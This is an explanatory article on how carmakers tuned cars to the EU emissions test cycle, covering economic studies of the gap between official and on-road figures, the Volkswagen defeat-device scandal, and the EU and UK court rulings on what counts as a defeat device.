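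TNO (2015) argued that as long as the CO2 targets relied on NEDC values, they would encourage carmakers to focus on improvements at low engine loads and would have only a limited effect on real emissions.

Stop/start systems are one example. According to Kadijk and Ligterink, idling accounts for about 12% of the fuel that a car without such a system uses in the NEDC. A stop/start system could therefore save at most about 12% in the test. It may save a similar amount in heavy city traffic, but it saves almost nothing on a motorway journey.

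Longer gear ratios similarly kept the engine speed of manual cars lower throughout the test. On the road, some drivers compensate by staying in a lower gear, which loses part of the benefit.

No rule prohibited carmakers from designing cars for the test cycle, and doing so had a fairly small effect on the gap between test and road results. Technologies that perform better in the test than on the road contributed about 3 percentage points to the gap in 2014, according to an ICCT analysis cited by Transport & Environment.

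#### An early warning about pollutants

The practice was known long before the EU set binding CO2 targets. Per Kågeson, a Swedish economist and former president of Transport & Environment, described it in *Cycle Beating and the EU test cycle for cars*, which he wrote for the group in November 1998. According to the group's *T&E first highlighted test manipulation 17 years ago*, Kågeson used measurements by Rototest, a Swedish testing firm, and concluded that carmakers were engaged in "a considerable amount of cycle-beating". Cars emitted large amounts of hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and ammonia at high engine loads. The European Commission had by then recognised the problem for lorries.

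Kågeson's paper identified the underlying weakness, which is that a carmaker has no regulatory reason to control emissions at heavy engine loads if the test covers only light ones. The paper concerned toxic pollutants, so it is not early evidence of the CO2 gap. High emissions at full power do not prove intent to exploit the test, because engines have long used extra fuel under heavy load to protect hot components, which also raises some of these pollutants. The term "cycle beating" later took on a narrower meaning as well. In its 2014 report, Transport & Environment used it for engines that detect a test and then emit less.

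#### Where an honest improvement ends

A carmaker's intent is difficult to establish from outside, so it is more practical to compare a change's effect in the test with its effect on the road. The part of the test saving that customers also get on the road is a genuine improvement, and the rest is test-specific tuning.

Low-resistance tyres can lower emissions on the road or mainly in the test, depending on how many of the cars sold have them. A carmaker that fits them to every car it sells has made a real improvement, even if its aim was a better official figure. If it uses them for the coast-down test but sells most of the cars with wider tyres, only a minority of its customers benefit.

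A stop/start system saves fuel for everyone who drives in town, but for most of them it saves less than the official figure implies. An "eco-mode", a setting that reduces fuel consumption but makes the car respond more slowly, also saves some fuel in real use. The amount depends on how often drivers select it, and Transport & Environment warned that tests could overstate how often they do. The 4% deduction lowers the official figure without saving any fuel.

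### How much the techniques explain

For the British Committee on Climate Change, the ICCT estimated how much each cause contributed to the gap. According to Transport & Environment's summary, test flexibilities accounted for 5 percentage points in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014, when the total gap was about 40%. Equipment such as air conditioning contributed another 8 points in 2014, up from about 5. The test procedure required this equipment to be off, so its share of the gap is weak evidence about carmakers' conduct.

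In their 2016 edition, Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that the road load explains more than a third of the gap and another that tolerances and flexibilities in testing explain more than half. The two shares can't be added, because they come from separate studies and the second probably includes part of the first, since the ICCT's 24 points cover both the coast-down and the laboratory test.

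Average official CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 16% between 2002 and 2010, from 167 to 140 g/km. A TNO study for the European Commission attributed about a third of this, or 9 g/km, to test-cycle flexibilities, as reported in Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*. Most of the remaining two thirds came from better technology.

Kadijk and Cuelenaere (2013), in *Bridging the gap between test cycle(s) and real life fuel economy*, used refuelling data from 300,000 vehicles in the Netherlands and found that fuel consumption had fallen by only 5.4% over the same period. They attributed one third of the official reduction to technology and two thirds to flexibilities, the reverse of the first calculation.

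The two results differ largely because of what they count. The first is the sum of the estimated effects of known techniques. The second counts every gram of reduction that did not appear on the road as a flexibility, so it also includes the effects of new equipment and of technology that does better in the test. It also compares the EU average with drivers in one country. The true share of flexibilities for those years is therefore probably between one third and two thirds. The share would be higher after 2010, when the ICCT's estimate of the flexibilities' contribution rose quickly.

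The contribution also varied widely between models. Kadijk and Cuelenaere give the example of a car that emits 139 g/km on the road, 60% more than its official value of 87 g/km. Eight steps make up the difference. They include the optimised road load and the 4% deduction, but also driving behaviour, maintenance and weather, which the carmaker does not control.

### Campaigners' claims and the industry's reply

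Transport & Environment describes most of these techniques as manipulation. It reported in 2015 that official emissions of new cars fell by 35.5 g/km after 2008, of which 13.3 g/km was real and 22.2 g/km was "hot air". For the Volkswagen Golf, one of its examples, the gap rose from 22% in 2012 to 41% in 2014, after a new generation went on sale. Between 2010 and 2014 the Golf's official emissions fell by 23 g/km, while its emissions on the road fell by less than 5 g/km.

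The 22.2 g/km covers all of the growth in the gap, and the report attributes part of that growth to extra equipment, so these figures do not show that manipulation caused all of the shortfall on the road.

Transport & Environment also argued that known factors could explain a gap of up to about 45%, while some Mercedes models had gaps above 50%. It called for an investigation into whether these cars contained software that recognised the test, though it acknowledged that a large gap did not prove this. The gap is weak evidence of such software, because the known factors vary from car to car and an estimate for typical cars does not limit how large the gap can be for others. The loophole for sloping tracks alone could have lowered the result by 37 g/km.

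The report supports its case with a test of six cars, which emitted 19 to 28% more than their official values, or 23% on average. Kadijk and Ligterink found the same range and average, probably from the same tests, so the report's figures should not count as independent confirmation.

Carmakers replied that they had followed the rules, and for many of the techniques this is correct. The regulation included the inertia classes and the 4% tolerance, and it did not limit battery charging. Kadijk and Ligterink, who had no reason to protect the industry, concluded that carmakers could optimise cars and test conditions significantly within the existing procedures. When the European Commission planned how to convert the CO2 targets to a new test, it proposed to count the inertia classes, battery charging and the 4% deduction as ordinary features of the old test. Transport & Environment objected,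 but the proposal suggests that the Commission did not regard these practices as violations.

The reply is less convincing for the coast-down. A carmaker's coast-down was within the rules only if the test car still represented the cars it sold, and outsiders could not check this. Tietge and colleagues note that regulators did not verify the road load coefficients carmakers submitted and that the public could not see them. TNO's results could reflect lawful choices of tyres and track, or preparation that went beyond the rules.

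## Why tuning to the test paid, and who bore the cost

The EU charged carmakers whose average CO2 emissions in the official test were over their target. They owed €5 per car for the first gram per kilometre over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars a year and was well over its target could save €95 million by lowering its official average by one gram, whether or not its cars burned less fuel on the road.

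Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied who gained and who lost when carmakers lowered the official figure in this way. In their online appendix, they calculate that a carmaker at the 2007 average of 146 g/km would have owed €1,280 per car under the full target of 130 g/km. The average car cost €22,250. No carmaker met the target when the European Commission announced it in 2007, but all did by 2014.

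### Evidence from Dutch fuel cards

The road data come from Travelcard, the Dutch fuel-card company that also supplied the ICCT. The study therefore checks the ICCT's methods, but its road data are not independent of the ICCT's.

According to the 2019 working paper, the company recorded 66 million visits to the pump between January 2004 and May 2015. Many of the mileages drivers entered were clearly wrong, so Reynaert and Sallee removed visits where, for example, the car had apparently covered less than 100 km or more than 3,000 km since the last one. They kept 24 million visits by about 266,000 drivers, in more than 2,500 versions of cars, where a version is a model with a particular fuel type and official fuel consumption.

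For each fuel stop, the researchers calculated the car's fuel consumption and measured the gap between it and the official value. For example, a driver who buys 45 litres after 671 km has used 6.7 litres per 100 km.

The gap could have grown because people drove differently or because traffic became worse. Reynaert and Sallee could test this because each version of a car stayed on the road for several years, alongside older and newer versions. If people drive versions from 2008 and 2009 in 2010, traffic and fuel prices are the same for both, so a difference in their gaps must come from something else. The researchers also compared versions of the same model and accounted for fuel type and how far each driver travelled in a year.

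The table shows how many percentage points larger the gap was for newer versions. The first two columns of figures compare them with versions from 1998 or earlier, and the last column compares them with all versions from before 2006.

| Year the version appeared | No adjustment | Adjusted for model, fuel, distance and time of driving | Also adjusted for the car's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
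| 2010 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| 2012 | 35.2 | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| 2014 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 33.7 |

Adjusting for a car's age requires an extra assumption, because age is the year of driving minus the year of release. Reynaert and Sallee assumed that the gap did not change between versions released before 2006. The adjustment lowers the estimate for 2014 by 7 points, but most of the rise remains.

They also found that differences between drivers of the same car version account for about 10% of the variation in fuel consumption on the road. Differences between versions account for much more, 62%, and the rest is variation between the same driver's visits to the pump.

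One of Reynaert and Sallee's checks is weaker than they suggest. Drivers may become less careful when a car is cheaper to run, which would widen the gap without any tuning. They reject this explanation, saying that diesel cars, which are cheaper to run, do not have a larger or faster-growing gap. But their appendix gives a rise of 49 points for diesel versions from 2014 and 32 points for petrol versions. Careless driving is still unlikely to be the main cause, because fuel consumption on the road fell by only about a tenth after 2008, which is too small a saving to have changed people's driving so much.

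Car versions that appeared between 1998 and 2006 had a gap of 12 to 20% between official and on-road fuel consumption. Average official consumption then fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. By 2014 the gap was almost 55%.

This is well above the 42% that the ICCT found for Travelcard cars built in 2017. Part of the difference is probably due to how the cars are dated. Reynaert and Sallee group cars by the year their version first appeared, and the newest versions had the largest gaps. The ICCT's figure for a given year also includes older versions still on sale.

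The rise matches the timing of the rules. The EU passed the CO2 target into law in 2009, applied it to 65% of each carmaker's sales in 2012 and to all sales from 2015. France and Spain linked car taxes to official CO2 values in 2008, Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010. Because these changes overlapped, the data can't separate the effect of the target from that of the taxes.

The study also has no comparison group of carmakers unaffected by the target. The EU adjusted the target for vehicle weight so that every carmaker faced a similar task. Reynaert and Sallee accept that their evidence is suggestive, but say they cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation.

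The gap grew substantially for all ten brands with the most data. Between 2010 and 2014, Renault, Toyota and Ford had the largest gaps, so the problem was not limited to European companies. In the researchers' version-by-version estimates, the average gap rose from about 8% for 1998 versions to 53% for 2014 versions. The standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varied between versions, rose only from 8 to 12 points.

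This pattern fits the incentives. Under a target for average emissions, a gram saved on a small car counted as much as a gram saved on a large one that sold equally well. Once engineers had learned to prepare one model for the test, they could use the same methods on others.

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. For example, if official consumption falls from 6 to 4 litres per 100 km while consumption on the road falls from 6.7 to 6, drivers get 0.7 litres of the 2-litre improvement, or 35%, and the other 65% exists only in the test.

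The estimate is close to that of Transport & Environment, which counted 22.2 of 35.5 g/km as unreal. Both figures cover everything that drivers did not receive, not only the part due to deliberate tuning.

### How buyers could gain from a misleading figure

A false fuel-consumption figure harms buyers who rely on it. Reynaert and Sallee argue that buyers may still have been better off, because meeting the target honestly would have made cars more expensive.

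In their model, a buyer cares about the full cost of a car:

full cost = p + β·x

In the model, p is the price, x is the true fuel consumption, and β is the lifetime cost of each extra unit of consumption. The carmaker reports a lower consumption, x − g, where g is the amount of tuning. A buyer who trusts the report expects a full cost of p + β·(x − g), while a fully informed buyer expects p + β·x. The model also allows for partly informed buyers.

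Without a CO2 target, tuning harms trusting buyers in two ways. It makes the car look cheaper to run, so the carmaker can charge more for it. It also leads some people to buy a car they would not have chosen if they had known its real fuel consumption.

With a target, the effect on prices can reverse. Real improvements add to the cost of each car, while preparing a test car is mostly a one-off expense. Each unit of tuning lets the carmaker leave out one unit of real improvement, and it may pass on some of the saving. For buyers who are completely fooled, the gain per car from one unit of tuning is

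ρ·(β + λ) − β

where ρ is the share of the saving that reaches the buyer through the price. A carmaker under a binding target spends β + λ on the last unit of improvement, which is λ more than the fuel saving is worth to the buyer. The loss from mistaken choices still has to come off this gain.

Suppose a real improvement of one litre per 100 km costs €2,600 per car and saves the owner €2,000 in fuel, but the carmaker tunes the car to the test instead. If it passes on 90% of the €2,600 it saves, the price is €2,340 lower, and the buyer gains €340 after paying for the extra fuel. If it passes on only 70%, the price is €1,820 lower, and the buyer loses €180.

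To see which effect is larger, Reynaert and Sallee estimated what buyers wanted from sales and prices in seven European countries before 2008. They then simulated the Dutch car market of 2007. In most of their simulations, the target requires a 5% cut in average consumption and carmakers tune the test by 5%, enough to meet the target without any real change. All buyers believe the official figure. The results are in euros per household, compared with honest carmakers under the same rules:

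| Situation | Effect through prices | Loss from mistaken choices | Total for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | −7 | −17 | −24 |
| 3% target, honest carmakers would shift sales to efficient models | +34 | −18 | +16 |
| 5% target, same method | +232 | −17 | +215 |
| 10% target, same method | +628 | −13 | +615 |
| 5% target, honest carmakers would add technology with rising costs | +142 | −16 | +126 |
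| 5% target, honest carmakers would add cheap technology | −358 | −17 | −375 |

The gain from tuning is large when compliance is expensive. Carmakers that didn't tune would have to change their prices to shift sales towards efficient models, and the median price would rise by €1,860. With tuning, buyers avoid most of that increase. The result also holds when some models are tuned more than others, although the loss from mistaken choices then almost doubles.

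The assumption in the last row matters most. Engineering estimates for the EU suggest that carmakers could save fuel for less than the fuel is worth to the owner. If these estimates are correct, the model's conclusion reverses, because an honest carmaker would have given buyers a better deal and tuning cost them €375. Reynaert and Sallee note that many economists consider such estimates too optimistic because they leave out hidden costs.

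The simulations also cover much less tuning than the road data suggest took place. Under the 5% target, buyers stop gaining once tuning exceeds about 9% of consumption. The measured gap rose by far more than that, although the real target was also stricter than 5%. The model gives good reason to think that buyers can gain from tuning, but it does not measure what European buyers gained or lost.

### The emissions the result leaves out

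"Buyer surplus", the measure in the table, covers only the private gains and losses of potential car buyers. It leaves out the harm from CO2, which was the reason for the target. Reynaert and Sallee state that tuning makes society as a whole worse off if the target was set at the right level.

In the main simulation with a 5% target, tuning raises the average fuel consumption of new cars by 6.3% compared with honest compliance. Most of the increase comes from carmakers skipping the cuts in fuel use that honest compliance would require. The rest comes from buyers choosing cars that use more fuel because all cars now seem cheap to run. Sales also rise by 4.6%, because cars seem cheap to run and prices are lower.

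A target that carmakers meet only through tuning could increase emissions, because the cars would be no cleaner than before but more people would buy them. The size of the effect depends on what happens to the old cars, since buyers may scrap or export the ones they replace.

Reynaert and Sallee value the missing reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per tonne of CO2, or 30 million tonnes a year. Much of this cost falls on future generations and people outside Europe, who did not benefit from the lower car prices.

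A regulator that knows about the tuning can set a stricter target to make up for it. But a stricter target also gives carmakers more reason to tune, and the label becomes less useful to buyers. A fuel tax avoids this problem because drivers pay it on the fuel they buy, regardless of how the car did on the test.

### Why testers and rivals did not stop it

Carmakers chose and paid the technical services that tested their cars. Reynaert and Sallee point out that test facilities funded by carmakers may have had little incentive to protect the integrity of the test. A strict tester risked losing customers to a more lenient one, and the tolerances in the procedure gave testers plenty of room to be lenient without breaking a rule.

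Carmakers could also choose which country's authority approved a car. Other EU countries recognised the approval, so a company could apply wherever it expected the easiest process. An authority that interpreted the rules strictly could not keep a car off its country's roads if another country had approved it. This arrangement explains why there was little resistance to tuning, but it does not prove that any particular tester or authority lowered its standards to win business.

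A carmaker that refused to tune its cars to the test was at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell identical cars that would average 140 g/km in a strict test. One takes 10 g/km off through tuning and meets the target of 130. The other reports 140 g/km and owes a penalty of €710 per car. Its labels also show higher fuel consumption, and its customers may pay more tax.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated this for each carmaker in turn and averaged the results. The profits do not account for the cost of the tuning.

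| | Without a target | With a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a carmaker that tunes while all others are honest | +20% | +38% |
| Profit of a carmaker that stays honest while all others tune | −10% | −16% |

Tuning was profitable even without a target, because it made cars more attractive to buyers. The target nearly doubled the reward for being the only company to tune and made it more expensive to be the only honest one. The exact percentages depend on the model, but carmakers had this incentive even if they didn't prefer cheating, since a company that would have liked an honest test still lost money if it alone didn't tune.

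Reynaert and Sallee suspect that carmakers also felt safe because their competitors were doing the same. A regulator can order one company to take its cars off the market, but it can hardly do this to most of the industry at once. Their model doesn't include this effect, so it remains a conjecture.

### How steps in a rule change the response

The EU target rewarded each gram cut on a sliding scale. Other rules have steps, which economists call notches, where a tiny change in the result moves a car into a different tax band or gives it a different target. If carmakers aim for these steps, unusually many cars will end up just on the favourable side, a pattern called bunching.

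The United States taxes cars with very poor fuel economy through the Gas Guzzler Tax. The tax starts at $1,000 for a car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps to $7,700 for a car rated below 12.5. Raising a rating from 22.4 to 22.5 saves $1,000, while raising it from 21.6 to 22.4 saves nothing. The fuel economy label has smaller steps because it rounds to whole numbers. A car rated at 28.4 is labeled 28, and one rated at 28.5 is labeled 29.

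Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualified for better tax treatment or a higher number on the label. No tax depends on the label, so showing buyers one extra mile per gallon was apparently reason enough to adjust a rating. The bunching of ratings just above a step does not show whether a carmaker made a small real improvement to the car or only found a way to raise its rating.

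Japan sets a fuel economy target for each weight class, and heavier classes have easier targets. A carmaker must meet the average of the targets for the cars it sells. It can therefore make compliance easier by adding a few kilograms to a car that is just too light for the next class.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used this system to test whether carmakers change a car's weight to suit the rule. Their 2014 working paper describes government data on all new cars sold from 2001 to 2013, with 1,100 to 1,700 versions each year. They sorted the cars into 10 kg weight bands and counted the versions in each band.

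They found more than twice as many versions at the start of each weight class as in the groups around it. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule whose classes were mostly 120 kg wide instead of 250 kg, and these clusters then moved to the new boundaries. Buyers' tastes or common engine sizes can't explain why the clusters moved with the rule, though they might explain a cluster at one weight.

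Ito and Sallee estimated the size of the effect by fitting a smooth curve to the number of versions at weights away from the boundaries. After an adjustment for the lighter cars that carmakers had made heavier, the curve approximates how many versions there would be at each weight without the rule. They estimate that the rule made 10% of versions heavier, by 110 kg on average.

Carmakers qualified for an easier target by making these cars heavier, which is different from tuning a test because it changed the product itself. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the policy was meant to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to other road users. Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year, a rough estimate based mainly on deaths in accidents.

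Steps make this behaviour easier to detect, because researchers only need to look at the official results on either side of the boundary. The EU's CO2 target has no steps, so Reynaert and Sallee needed millions of fuel records instead. A pass-or-fail limit, such as the NOx limit or a capability threshold for AI models, is a single step.

The EU target also depends on weight, but it rises in a straight line, so no particular weight is worth aiming for. A carmaker whose cars are 100 kg heavier on average may emit 4.6 g/km more. Making cars lighter therefore benefits carmakers less than it would if the target ignored weight.

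Governments adjust targets for weight or size because a single target would be much harder to meet for companies that make large cars. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets spread the costs more efficiently than a single target. A single target worked better still if carmakers could trade. Those with efficient cars could then sell their surplus, and nobody gained by adding weight. The EU did not allow trading, but carmakers could agree to meet the target jointly.

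## When the car recognises the test

With the tuning described so far, a car's engine mostly worked the same way on the rollers as on the road. Volkswagen went further with software that detected when its diesel cars were on the rollers, kept NOx emissions low during the test, and let them rise in ordinary driving.

Many diesel engines reduce NOx by sending some exhaust back into the cylinders, a technique called exhaust gas recirculation. The returned gas contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and less NOx forms. But the engine also becomes less efficient and produces more soot and CO2, as Cockerill (2026) explains in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*. Because the NOx limit applied only in the laboratory, a carmaker could have both a clean test result and an efficient engine if the car used different settings on the road.

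### The road tests in California

In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable instruments that measured the exhaust. The ICCT had commissioned the work to find out whether diesels built for the strict American limits were cleaner on the road than European ones. The five routes included motorways, city streets and a hilly rural road, and the researchers also drove one car almost 4,000 km to Seattle and back.

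Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The American limit was 0.043 g/km, about half the Euro 6 limit. The paper reports emissions as multiples of the American limit, which the last column converts into grams per kilometre.

| Car | How it cleans NOx from the exhaust | Road result as a multiple of the limit | In g/km |
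|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | A trap stores NOx, and the engine regularly burns extra fuel to clear it | 15 to 35 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | The car injects a urea solution (AdBlue) ahead of a catalyst | 5 to 20 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| BMW X5 | Urea solution and catalyst | 1 or less, except on the hilly route | 0.043 or less, with the same exception |

Both Volkswagens met the limit on the standard American test cycle in a state laboratory. Traffic and driving style could hardly explain their higher emissions on the road, since the BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of road. But the researchers had tested only one car of each model, and a defect could also have caused the high readings. They did not claim that software was responsible.

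The results went to the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the EPA's later notice of violation, Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. The Californian regulator tested updated cars and found only a limited benefit.

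The regulator's engineers then changed the test. Its letter to Volkswagen describes a special cycle that repeatedly ran one part of the standard schedule on the rollers. NOx kept rising during the drive, although the catalyst was hot enough to work. The engineers had reproduced the problem in a laboratory, where traffic and weather could not affect the results, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted what they found.

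The two agencies made clear they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after this threat of a sales ban, in early September 2015, when the road results had been public for 16 months. The EPA's notice, issued on 18 September, covered about 482,000 cars and put their NOx emissions at 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

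Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in penalties, mostly in the United States, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. Criminal cases continue in Germany. Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud in 2025, though the verdict is not yet final, and that another trial with six defendants opened there in November 2026. The six are accused of failing to stop the production and sale of cars they knew contained the software. The two whose lawyers have spoken so far reject the charges.

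### What the software looked for

According to the EPA's notice, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn at up to 120 km/h while nobody steers, which almost never happens on a road.

*Crossley Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft Summary*, a summary of an English judgment, describes software with two modes. In the first, exhaust gas recirculation was on, and NOx stayed low enough for the car to pass the test. Once the software detected that the car was no longer being tested, it switched to the second mode, which turned recirculation off or reduced it significantly. On an ordinary trip, the switch sometimes happened shortly after the engine started.

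In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for such functions in the software itself. Carmakers keep their source code secret, so the researchers worked with firmware images, the compiled programs that run on a car's engine computer. They wrote a tool that analyses an image without running it and searches for code that compares the distance a car has covered with stored curves of distance against time.

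A fixed test cycle is easy to recognise from the distance covered over time. A car on the NEDC has always covered about 1 km after 195 seconds, 4 km after 780 seconds and 11 km after 1,180 seconds. The stored curves set upper and lower limits around these distances. A car that stays within the limits is very probably on the rollers, because a real journey soon goes outside them.

The tool found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 images, which spanned eight years. The images were not a random sample, and a single model can have many software versions, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of all diesel cars had such a device. The tool also finds only the kind of code it was built to find, and code alone does not show how much more NOx a car emits.

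The researchers found that the Fiat 500X uses a simpler method, a timer. The software regularly clears the NOx trap for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts, then largely stops. The NEDC lasts less than 20 minutes. This method depends only on the test's length, yet for anyone who drives for more than half an hour it has nearly the same effect as detecting the test.

Manufacturers had used software in a similar way well before this. In October 1998 seven makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government over about 1.3 million engines. The engines met the NOx limit in the official test, but on the motorway their software changed the fuel injection to save fuel, and NOx rose to as much as three times the limit. The companies did not admit breaking the law, but they paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend much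 more on cleaner engines, for a total of about $1 billion.

According to the government, the truck software responded to steady motorway driving, which the test barely included, so it did not need to identify the test. Courts in Europe now disagree about whether this kind of function is a defeat device.

### The definition and the EU Court's reading

Regulation 715/2007, the EU law behind the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits, bans defeat devices. Under its Article 3(10), a part or function of a car is a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

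- It senses temperature, speed, engine speed or any other parameter.
- It does so "for the purpose of" activating, changing, delaying or switching off any part of the emission control system.
- It makes that system less effective in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use.

Article 5(2) allows exceptions, mainly where the function is needed to protect the engine from damage or to keep the car safe to drive.

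The dispute is about whether "purpose" means only that the function exists to adjust the emission controls, as every such function does, or that it exists to do better in the test. The definition supports the first meaning because it does not mention a test. The exceptions also support it, because a function aimed at the test would hardly ever need to be excused as engine protection. The word "defeat" supports the second meaning because it suggests that there is something to defeat. So does the fact that engine software adjusts emission controls all the time for ordinary reasons.

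The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the definition of a defeat device on 17 December 2020, in case C-693/18, which arose from a French investigation of a carmaker's diesel engines. It held that software which detects the approval test and improves emission control during it is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. It also limited the exception for protecting the engine to immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while someone is driving, so a carmaker cannot rely on gradual clogging or ageing.

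On 14 July 2022 the Court ruled in three Austrian cases on a different function, called a temperature window. Volkswagen had released a software update to remove the test recognition from its cars, but the new software fully recirculated exhaust only between 15 and 33°C. Outside that range it reduced the rate linearly, reaching zero after a further 10 degrees. It also reduced the rate above an altitude of 1,000 metres.

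The Court held that this was a defeat device because "normal use" means the conditions drivers usually meet in the EU, where temperatures below 15°C are common. A carmaker can justify such a window only if it is strictly necessary to avoid an immediate and dangerous failure and no other technical solution existed at the time of approval. Even then, the exception does not apply to a function that would have to operate for most of the year.

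### The High Court's narrower reading

The High Court in London reached a different conclusion on 10 July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million drivers against many of the large carmakers. The trial covered 20 sample cars and roughly 40 alleged devices. The drivers alleged that about seven of the devices recognised the test, and that the others only made emission control work better in the test than outside it. Cockerill notes that nobody claimed any of the cars had the same device as Volkswagen's.

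She describes both sides as taking extreme positions. Under the drivers' argument, a function would be unlawful even if it cut exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10°C. That would make almost every Euro 5 and Euro 6 car unlawful. Some of the carmakers came close to claiming that they could do whatever they liked as long as the car passed the test.

The High Court's reading in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) is closer to the carmakers'. According to the summary of the judgment, a defeat device must sense one or more parameters of the test, including its boundaries, and operate with the purpose of making emission control work better during the test. There must be an intention to treat the test differently, so showing that a function makes emission control less effective on the road is not enough.

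EU rulings made after the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, so Cockerill did not have to follow the 2022 decisions on temperature windows. The 2020 decision came two weeks before the cut-off, but it concerned software that detected the test, so it is easier to reconcile with her reading. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that she chose not to follow several important EU Court rulings.

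She also recorded what she would have found under a broader definition. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling on how the case should proceed, lists these findings for four of the five carmakers:

| Carmaker | Sample cars | Alleged devices | Unlawful | Unlawful under a broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
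| Renault | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ford | 6 | not listed | 0 | not listed |

According to the court's summary, a broader definition would have led to findings against all five manufacturers, including Ford. Most of the allegations would still have failed. But one car can have several alleged devices, and 12 of the 20 cars would have contained an unlawful one by the drivers' count, whereas only three did under the narrow definition.

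The Mercedes device controlled the temperature of the engine's coolant. Normally, coolant starts to flow through the radiator once it reaches 95°C. The device kept it cooler than that only when the air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure matched test conditions. Cooler coolant tends to reduce NOx. The device also had a timer, which ran slightly longer than the NEDC if the car started within the test's permitted temperature range. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this design, there were few documents about it, and the German approval authority had already made findings against the device. Cockerill concluded from this that the device was aimed at the test. Mercedes had removed it with an update in December 2015.

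In two Peugeot-Citroën cars, the software split the main fuel injection in two when seven conditions were met. These conditions coincided with the fastest part of the NEDC. Cockerill accepted that the main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but in a road test the function was active for only one second. She found that it gave its greatest benefit in the NEDC, and counted it as a device that recognises the test.

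According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), Cockerill found that the Mercedes device did not make emission control less effective. Oddly, the narrow reading covers this function, which had no proven effect on the air, because it was aimed at the test, but excludes others that made emission control worse on the road.

The ruling may not be final. Cockerill refused the drivers permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports. Their lawyers intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). They argue that the definition is too narrow and conflicts with the EU Court's case law.

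Constable allowed a trial on damages to go ahead against Mercedes alone and put the claims against the other four carmakers on hold. One Mercedes driver who paid £20,746 is claiming £8,140. The drivers' lawyers attribute more than half of that to the risk that the authorities could have taken the car off the road. Mercedes has told the court it owes buyers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

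### Cold weather under both readings

Whether a car that recirculates less exhaust in the cold has a defeat device depends on how the term is defined. The design can be justified, because cold exhaust gas can leave deposits and condensation in the system. But the laboratory test takes place at 20 to 30°C, so reducing recirculation at any temperature below that range does not change the official result.

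Under the temperature window in the Austrian cases, recirculation runs at its full rate at 20°C, at half that rate at 10°C, and not at all at 5°C. In much of northern and central Europe, the car would run with reduced emission control for most of the year.

The table applies the rulings to three possible designs, leaving aside the exceptions for engine protection and safety. The last column uses Cockerill's alternative findings, in which normal conditions range from 3 to 30°C.

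| Recirculation falls below | EU Court | High Court | High Court's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C, the edge of the test | Defeat device | Defeat device if the carmaker chose 20°C because of the test | Defeat device if tests prove an effect |
| 15°C | Defeat device | Lawful unless aimed at the test | Defeat device if tests prove an effect |
| 0°C | Probably a defeat device | Lawful unless aimed at the test | Lawful |

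The entry for 0°C under the EU Court is uncertain because the Court did not set a lowest normal temperature. Frost is common in much of the EU, but a function that operates only in frost is easier to justify, since it is inactive for most of the year.

The narrow reading gives carmakers a lot of freedom. A temperature threshold a few degrees below the test range looks less suspicious than one exactly at its edge, yet it can affect almost as many journeys. Carmakers also do not have to show that the engine needs the protection, because a court considers that question only after it has found a defeat device.

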